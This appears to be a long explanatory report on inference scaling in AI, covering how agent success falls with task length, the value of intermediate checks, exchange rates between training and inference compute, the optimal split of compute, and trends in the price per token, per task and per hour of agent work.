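Repeated runs of the same task can help to settle this. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at length 2t, so the horizon for four successes in a row is a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was shorter only by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. Another analysis found that repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if runs were independent. So success depends more on the task, and less on luck during the run, than the half-life model implies. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in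 METR's older data suggest, if anything, that the failure rate rises during a task, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

Studies that directly vary task length also give mixed results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a 2026 study with 10,664 runs, a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, a strong model was nearly perfect up to some length, and then its success rate collapsed. Success fell fastest on a cipher task in which one wrong edit spoils every later step, as Ord's model assumes. In *Beyond pass@1*, another 2026 study, with ten models and 23,392 runs, average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1 on the longest. Some models did worse than a constant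 failure rate predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 22 per cent of the long tasks instead of the predicted 33, probably because agents tend to persist in their mistakes.

### Checking the work along the way

The half-life model is most useful for showing how much checks help. The same 8-hour task, with a half-life of 2 hours, can be divided into four 2-hour parts. After each part, the agent goes on if its work passes a check. Otherwise it restores the last good state and tries again, with up to five attempts per part. The table compares this with checking only at the end, also with five attempts, for checks that miss different shares of failures. Every check accepts all correct work.

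| Share of failures the check misses | Check only at the end | Check after each part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 88% |
| 10% | 23% | 63% |
| Half | 11% | 20% |
| All | 6% | 6% |

With a perfect check, the four-part version also needs less compute, about 15 hours of work on average instead of 35, because a mistake in the first part no longer wastes the work on the other three. Most of the benefit disappears if the check misses half of the failures.

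AISI likewise reports the strongest gains where agents can test their own work, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models can't test their answers this way, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 9 points when the models received no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. An agent's own opinion of its work is a much weaker check. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success on app tasks fell from 49 to 34 per cent when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

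## How much training compute is inference compute worth?

A developer who wants an agent to succeed more often can let it work for longer or pay to train a better model. To choose, the developer needs to know how much more inference compute makes up for using a tenth of the training compute. Estimates for a board game, programming and exam questions range from about 5 to 100 times as much.

### What a tenfold increase buys

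In the two o1 charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), accuracy on AIME problems rises in a nearly straight line. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord judges in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each covers almost exactly a factor of 100. Over that range, more thinking raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. He finds much the same rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a similar set of problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, though accuracy levels off sooner or rises more slowly for some other models and tests.

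Sampling many separate answers improved o1's score much less than longer thinking did. o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. If all the answers were about equally long, a thousandfold increase in compute added 19 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase. Percentage-point gains always shrink near 100 per cent, so odds make a fairer comparison. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 4 with longer thinking and about 1.7 with sampling.

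ARC Prize plots each model's score against its cost per task, with a line connecting the model's results at different reasoning settings. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, where the software around the model, called the harness, can matter more than spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 at its "max" effort setting with the standard harness, which carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. At the "high" setting, with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5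 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after each action. Cost curves on this benchmark are comparable only if the models used the same harness.

### How the curves move between generations

Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3 on the same test, and that o3 needs about three times as many to match GPT-5 on software tasks and GPQA. If scores rise 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a model that needs a third as many tokens scores about 14 points higher with the same number of tokens. The slope seems to stay roughly the same from one model to the next, so each generation scores higher with the same number of tokens but still needs exponentially more compute for further gains.

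Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for this pattern across many companies' models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grouped published test runs by half-year of release and number of tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On four benchmarks, the curves of score against tokens moved up over time, but their slopes showed no consistent trend, and on AIME the slope fell steadily. The token budget at which scores peaked generally grew, with a test of long-document reasoning as the main exception.

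Scores levelled off at some budget in every period. This plateau is limited evidence that longer thinking stops helping, because each point averages a different set of models. The models that write the most tokens are not always the best, so the average can flatten even if every model would still gain from thinking longer.

### Ord's split of the gains from reasoning training

A reasoning model makes better use of a given number of tokens than its base model does, and it can use many more of them. Ord separated these effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, using test results that Epoch AI had collected for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and measured how far the base model fell below it. That gap is the gain at equal tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

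| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains had up to 30 times as many tokens, and so cost about 30 times as much for every question.

Anthropic has not said which model it started from. Ord assumed, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had before him, that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic started from a better model, part of the gap at equal tokens would come from that improvement, and the gain from reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

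Ho and Berg had compared the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking was switched off, and credited about half of the improvement to training. But with thinking off, the reasoning model still wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as the base model's, so they counted some of the benefit of extra tokens as a benefit of training.

The split between training and inference also depends on the length at which the two models are compared. The base model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens. If it would have gained nothing from them, a comparison at the longer length would attribute all 34 points on MATH to training. Ord accepts that the training made the longer chains useful. His figures are best read as a guide to costs, because a company pays for the extra tokens with every answer. They also come from one pair of models.

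### The price of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could still be an efficient way to improve models if adding more of it kept working. Ord doubts this, because the training line in OpenAI's o1 chart rises only from about 33 to 66 per cent over a factor of 100, roughly half the slope of the line for thinking time. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much inference. A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 shows a similar rate, with accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as training compute grew 10,000-fold from an early o1 to the final o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the axis probably counts only the compute for reasoning training, because the first o1 on the chart would be unlikely to score about 25 per cent with 10,000 times less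 total compute than o3.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because companies started from such a small amount. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises total training compute by only 9 per cent, for a gain that would otherwise take three times as many tokens per answer. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point, and Ord thought in October that the other leading companies were close to it.

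He also estimated how much compute a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. OpenAI made each such jump with about 100 times more pretraining compute. He equates this with 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore a million times more reinforcement learning compute. In the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require models to write far more tokens.

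Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with part of this. It says that on tasks a model can already solve given enough inference, adding inference often works better than adding reinforcement learning. It also suggests that Ord understates the returns to inference because he mostly leaves out methods such as best-of-n.

Epoch AI objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast, and that the evidence on reinforcement learning is weak because the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts without numbers. It gives more weight to a third objection, that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make reinforcement-learning compute as effective as inference compute. OpenAI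 also had little reason to economise on o1 and o3 while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and algorithms have probably improved since.

Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before, although these tasks tend to need long outputs. So the exchange rate between training and inference compute can't hold at every scale, because a model with no reasoning training won't match o3 just by writing 100 times as much. Both sides accept that the gains come largely through longer outputs. The exact amount of compute needed for further gains from reinforcement learning is much less certain, and settling it would take training curves that companies keep private.

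### Exchange rates for training as a whole

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated 2,800 snapshots of them by playing them against each other. Jones then varied how many positions the program searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search at the same rating, until the program was searching only one position. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had thought of search compute as much cheaper than training compute. His later explanation was that a search has to improve only one move, whereas training has to improve play everywhere.

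Jones's rate makes Ord's estimate less extreme. If 10 times more training compute is worth 15 times more search compute, then 100 times more training is worth 225 times more search, and the matching increase in reinforcement learning compute is about 50,000-fold instead of a million-fold. That is still far more than a company could manage if it already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

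Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the Hex experiment in their 2023 report for Epoch AI and found that the amount of search needed to offset a cut in training falls as programs get stronger. Weak programs needed about 40 times more search to offset a tenfold cut in training, while strong ones needed only about 5 times more. For perfect play there was no tradeoff, because a single combination of training and search minimized both kinds of compute.

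Villalobos and Atkinson also analysed AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. With only ten submissions allowed, using 28 times more inference compute had the same effect as using ten times more training compute. With unlimited submissions, a million times more inference compute could match a thousand times more training compute, or 100 times more inference for each tenfold increase in training. They have little confidence in the second result because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and because results on easier mathematics problems levelled off.

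The best estimate for recent language models is Ruiloba Portilla's. He compared published models that used about 10²⁴ training operations with models that used about 10²⁵. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens and the second 111,300. He estimates that ten times as much training compute reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 10¹·⁴, or about 25, although his token counts give a factor of about 14.

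| Task | Extra inference that replaces a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|
| Hex, strong programs | 5× |
| Hex, Jones's overall fit | 15× |
| Hex, weak programs | 40× |
| Programming, ten submissions | 28× |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | 100× |
| GPQA, published models | 14× to 25× |

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison is less controlled than the Hex experiment. The training figures for most commercial models are outside estimates, and models with more training compute may also be newer and better designed. The second problem doesn't apply to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train the larger model, and it scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

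### Easy questions, hard questions and the number of users

The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varies by question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, given extra inference compute on mathematics problems, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once. The comparison held the amount of training data fixed, so the larger model took about 14 times as much compute both to train and to generate each token.

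If both options have the same total budget, the smaller model can use the compute it saved in training to answer questions. Let M be how many times larger the big model is, and R the number of tokens that users will generate divided by the number of training tokens. The smaller model can then use

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

times its usual compute on each question. The 3 appears because training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give these multiples:

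| R (generated tokens ÷ training tokens) | Compute per question for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

A model with few users can therefore run about 16 times as long per question as one with many. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference generally worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, was low. The larger model usually did better on hard questions, or with many users. None of their inference methods made much progress on the very hardest questions at any budget.

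Two features of the test favoured inference compute. The larger model got no extra inference compute, although it might have gained from some too. The smaller model used whichever method worked best at each level of difficulty, and those levels were set using the known correct answers. Beam search, for example, beat best-of-n on fairly hard problems but got worse with more compute on easy ones, apparently because it exploited flaws in the verifier. A real system would have to estimate the difficulty first, which takes a good deal of compute. Snell and colleagues estimated it by scoring 2,048 answers to each question, but did not count that compute.

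### The cheapest split

An exchange rate also shows how a company should divide its compute. Let T be training compute and I all the inference compute that the model will use in its lifetime. Suppose that a tenfold cut in training takes 10^α times more inference to offset. A small cut in training of 1 per cent then saves 0.01 × T and adds about 0.01 × α × I of inference. At the cheapest point the two amounts are equal, so T = α × I, and

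training's share = α ÷ (1 + α).

For Ruiloba Portilla's α of 1.4, the share is 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58 per cent. For Jones's rate it is 54 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the general rule and, taking α as about 1 for simplicity, recommends allocating roughly equal compute to training and inference. According to the paper, OpenAI seemed to be doing so already. Sam Altman had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, and training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

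The difference between 50 and 58 per cent hardly matters. The table shows the total compute needed for the same performance if α is 1.4, relative to the split that needs the least.

| Share spent on training | Total compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.03 |
| 30% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.01 |
| 58% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 1.41 |

The 58 per cent is also approximate, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens instead of operations, and a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and divide a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between size and data, the model becomes about 3.2 times larger. Measured in operations, his 25-fold rate then falls to about 8-fold and the 14-fold rate to 4.5-fold, and the optimal share for training drops to 47 or 40 per cent. The evidence therefore supports only a roughly even split between training and inference.

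The rule applies only while training and inference compute can replace each other. Extra inference can't replace any more training once a model has reached its plateau, and training can't replace any more inference once a program searches only a single position. Companies also have to guess how popular a model will be before they train it, and they can buy the compute for later users after prices have fallen.

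The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. By Ord's figures, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning reduces inference compute by about two-thirds, so α is about 0.5, and total compute is lowest when reinforcement learning uses half as much as lifetime inference. Even at Ord's unfavourable rate, a company whose users generate enough tokens could benefit from using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though it still could not afford a million-fold increase.

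### Training a model for repeated sampling

Most of these comparisons start from models that developers had already trained. Roberts and colleagues asked how a company should train a model if it knows in advance that it will sample many answers. Their Train-to-Test law adds one term to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᶜ.

L measures error and is low when at least one of k answers is likely to be right. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other letters to data. E is the error that remains however large N, D and k become. The last term reflects the power law in samples, under which each extra answer helps less than the one before.

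Training compute, 6 × N × D, and inference compute per token position, 2 × N × k, both have fixed budgets. For an inference budget C, k = C ÷ (2N), so a model half the size can write twice as many answers. A larger model reduces the second term of the formula but raises the last, and the increase in the last term makes the best size smaller. A smaller model also uses less compute per training token, so the same training budget covers more data. Training a small model on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends is called overtraining.

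Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They trained 21 of these themselves to test the overtrained range that earlier experiments had left out. The table compares the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style one on four of their eight tests, with the same training and inference budgets. The scores are coverage, and model sizes are in brackets.

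| Test | Overtrained model | Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |

The small overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests. With this budget, a 37-million-parameter model can be trained on about 115 billion tokens and generate 27 answers, while a 901-million-parameter model can be trained on about 4.7 billion tokens and generate one. Fine-tuning reduced the small models' advantage on some tests but did not eliminate it. On SciQ, after one kind of fine-tuning, the small model scored 66.8 per cent and the large one 57.6 per cent.

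These results may not carry over to large models. Every model tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times the largest one tested. Some scores are so low that a few lucky guesses could affect them. The law also predicts coverage, so a system without a good verifier would keep only part of the gain. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues that found a critical size below which models can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. That fits the results of Snell and colleagues on hard questions, and those of Brown and colleagues, whose larger Llama model usually had higher coverage than the smaller one on difficult programming problems.

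Companies already train their smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, mainly to make each answer cheaper. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Meta's Llama 2 7B on about 290 and Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 890. Ruiloba Portilla finds that new models have shrunk by roughly 40 per cent a year relative to the size the rule recommends.

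## Is longer thinking making AI more expensive to run?

Developers can often replace some training compute with inference compute. The training cost per query falls as people use the model more, but the reasoning cost doesn't, because every query needs its own chain of thought. For example, if training costs $1 billion and reasoning costs $0.30 per query, training works out to $1 per query over 1 billion queries and $0.10 over 10 billion, while reasoning still costs $0.30.

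| Queries | Training cost per query | Reasoning cost per query | Total per query | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $4 billion |
| 100 billion | $0.01 | $0.30 | $0.31 | $31 billion |

If another $2 billion of training halved the reasoning each query needs, it would save $0.15 per query and pay for itself after about 13 billion queries.

Users share one part of the running cost. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If requests are 8,000 tokens long, each extra user makes tokens cheaper until about 870 people share the rack. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and adding users saves nothing more. With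 25,000-token requests, the saving stops at about 130 users. A company with millions of customers can easily fill its racks, so gaining more customers does little to reduce its cost per token.

### Three prices that move differently

Providers post a price per token. The price of a finished task also depends on how much the model writes and reads:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task.

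Input and output tokens usually have separate prices, so a real calculation has two such terms. The price of a fixed level of performance is the lowest price per task among models that reach it. An invented example shows how the three can diverge.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Price per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 2,000 | $0.02 | 50% |
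| This year's best | $5 | 40,000 | $0.20 | 80% |
| This year's small model | $0.50 | 4,000 | $0.002 | 50% |

Tokens from the best available model now cost half as much as before, but completing a task with it costs ten times more. Last year's level of performance now costs a tenth of what it did then.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it cut the price of storing text for the model to read again by 75 per cent. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the average task in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests, cost $3.69 with Fable 5.1, up from $3.14 with Fable 5. The article attributes the increase to more expensive answers and reasoning.

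### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages, and then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. The middle columns of the table include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

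| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

They summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The software result is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a price rise. Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

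Better algorithms and smaller models explain much of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much by looking at open models, because anyone can run these and competition keeps profits low. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score on open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves a factor of about 3.2 for algorithms and smaller models.

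Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If a given amount of inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next point of accuracy takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times more. The range is rough because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond but slowed much less on the other two benchmarks.

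### What happened to the average price

A buyer who always switches to the best-value model gets the full benefit of these falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured what happened across the whole market for text and code, using 21,024 posted prices. Following each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026 shows a fall of only 7 per cent a year, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead. Zhu therefore estimated

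log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect,

where capability is a single number fitted to each model's benchmark scores, and the month effects trace the price at constant capability. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their capability rose so much that, at the prices the market put on capability, it was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59.

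The 40 per cent estimate depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale behaved differently for models from different years, perhaps because the questions were in the newer models' training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall to 29 per cent a year, with an interval that included zero. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, and it uses list prices, which exclude the discounts that large customers negotiate.

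Zhu's November 2026 paper does not establish whether the price per task fell or rose. That month, Zhu withdrew a result on the price per task from the August version because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and could not show how much each model had written on earlier dates.

A 40 per cent fall means that prices shrink by a factor of 1.7 a year, far less than 5 to 10. Zhu averages over everything on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest route to a given score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall a year, which according to Zhu also follows the cheapest route to each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A company that keeps its software on the same model for two years may therefore see almost none of the savings in these studies.

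### Ord's argument about the hourly cost of agents

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but METR measures the best an agent can do, largely regardless of cost. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's 50 per cent horizon ÷ length of that horizon in human hours.

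If the length of tasks AI agents can complete and the cost of running them on those tasks both triple each year, agents stay equally cost-competitive with people. If costs grow faster than task length, the trend in task length increasingly reflects what agents can do at a price few would pay.

Ord could not use METR's total spending, because METR often runs an agent long after its results stop improving. He instead used a METR chart of time horizon against spending, where each agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens. On each curve he marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot, and the point where spending 10 per cent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent. The table gives some of his readings.

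| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. It also fails half of those tasks. Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots, though the correlation was weak there. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

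He acknowledges that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, so those estimates may be several times too high.

The method can also overstate what a typical task costs. METR fits a time horizon to successes on tasks of every length, so a model's 90-minute horizon depends partly on a few successes on much longer tasks. Suppose the model solves 90-minute tasks for $5 and some 4-hour tasks for $20. The longer successes count only if the spending limit is at least $20, and dividing $20 by the 1.5-hour horizon gives about $13 an hour, even though the 90-minute tasks cost about $3 an hour and the 4-hour tasks cost $5 an hour.

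### Is the extra cost temporary?

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best at its release, so the comparison leaves out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell about ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall fivefold in a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times.

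At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Even o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Epoch AI adds that the decline in costs may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of small models distilled from larger ones.

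These falling prices are consistent with Ord's claim that the newest abilities are expensive at first. They shorten the wait until a given ability becomes affordable, but the wait will still grow from one ability to the next if each starts out at a higher multiple of the human cost.

Whether longer thinking is making AI more expensive to run depends on why an agent uses more compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, separates two reasons. The agent may be doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost. Only the second kind of growth has to stop when the agent becomes as expensive as the person.

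Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $6, which is 5 per cent of the engineer's $120. If its successor does a four-hour job for $24, the cost has quadrupled but is still 5 per cent of the engineer's. If the successor costs $240 for the same job, the share rises to 50 per cent, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive as the engineer.

Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to the size of the task up to some length, after which each further gain takes much more compute. He suspects that progress in 2025 mostly extended the proportional part, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence of what happened. Ord's readings do show the cost of one agent, GPT-5, rising from 11 to 100 per cent of the engineer's,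 but only as it approaches its limit. A customer can avoid most of that cost by giving the agent shorter jobs.

### How much compute goes to running models

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and development. Inference probably accounts for more than half of the 2025 total, because the figures seem to leave out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting these would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. If all of that is inference, the share used to serve customers rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Research and development also includes some inference, as in reinforcement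 learning.

Running agents requires a different mix of hardware from training models. To write each token, a chip has to read the stored computations for everything in the context, so with long contexts memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request held 8,000 tokens. With requests 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens, they could write only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

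Epoch AI's *Publications* page gives a newer estimate, from November 2026, that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. It measures how much agent work the chips could do, not what companies actually use them for.

### Shortages, prices and access

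Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens processed was growing about 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many of the extra tokens come from small models that need little compute. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agent tasks with long contexts, the most demanding kind of work, now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models.

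Computing power seems to be in short supply. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak times and agreed to rent a whole data center from its rival xAI, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third at nearly $10 billion.

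A 30 per cent rise in rental prices would only reduce the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score from 5- to 10-fold to 4- to 8-fold. But providers can charge more than their costs when demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

Buyers can already choose from a wide range of prices. The table shows figures that Tom's Hardware took from the Intelligence Index in September 2026.

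| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.69 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 60 | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 59 | $0.58 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3, low effort | 48 | $0.24 |

The two Kimi K3 rows come closest to isolating the cost of longer thinking because they compare two effort settings of the same model. The higher setting scores 12 points more and costs 3.5 times as much. A different model, Luna, outscores the lower setting at about a fifth of the price, so a customer who wants a moderate score does better to switch models than to adjust the effort.

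Consumers mostly see the difference in subscription tiers. Providers have largely kept their standard prices and added more expensive plans, such as ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month alongside Plus at $20. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the best models keeps rising, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to use them.

Cheaper tokens have not necessarily meant smaller bills. Paid token use rose 25-fold in a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Uber used up its annual AI budget in a few months. The most popular model on OpenRouter over the previous month was Luna, with close to 12 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and large companies often buy directly from the developers, but hardware limits also favor more efficient models.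 Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones.

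## How does inference scaling change forecasts of AI progress?

When the newest abilities are expensive, forecasters have to predict both when an AI system can first do a job and when it can do the job at a price people will pay. Forecasts that extrapolate only training compute can get both dates wrong.

### What training compute leaves out

According to an Epoch AI estimate, the compute used to pretrain large language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Suppose a job needs a model with 100 times as much training compute as today's best. At fivefold a year, that model is almost three years away. But a developer might manage the job now by giving the current model more inference compute. Forethought gives a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

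effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute.

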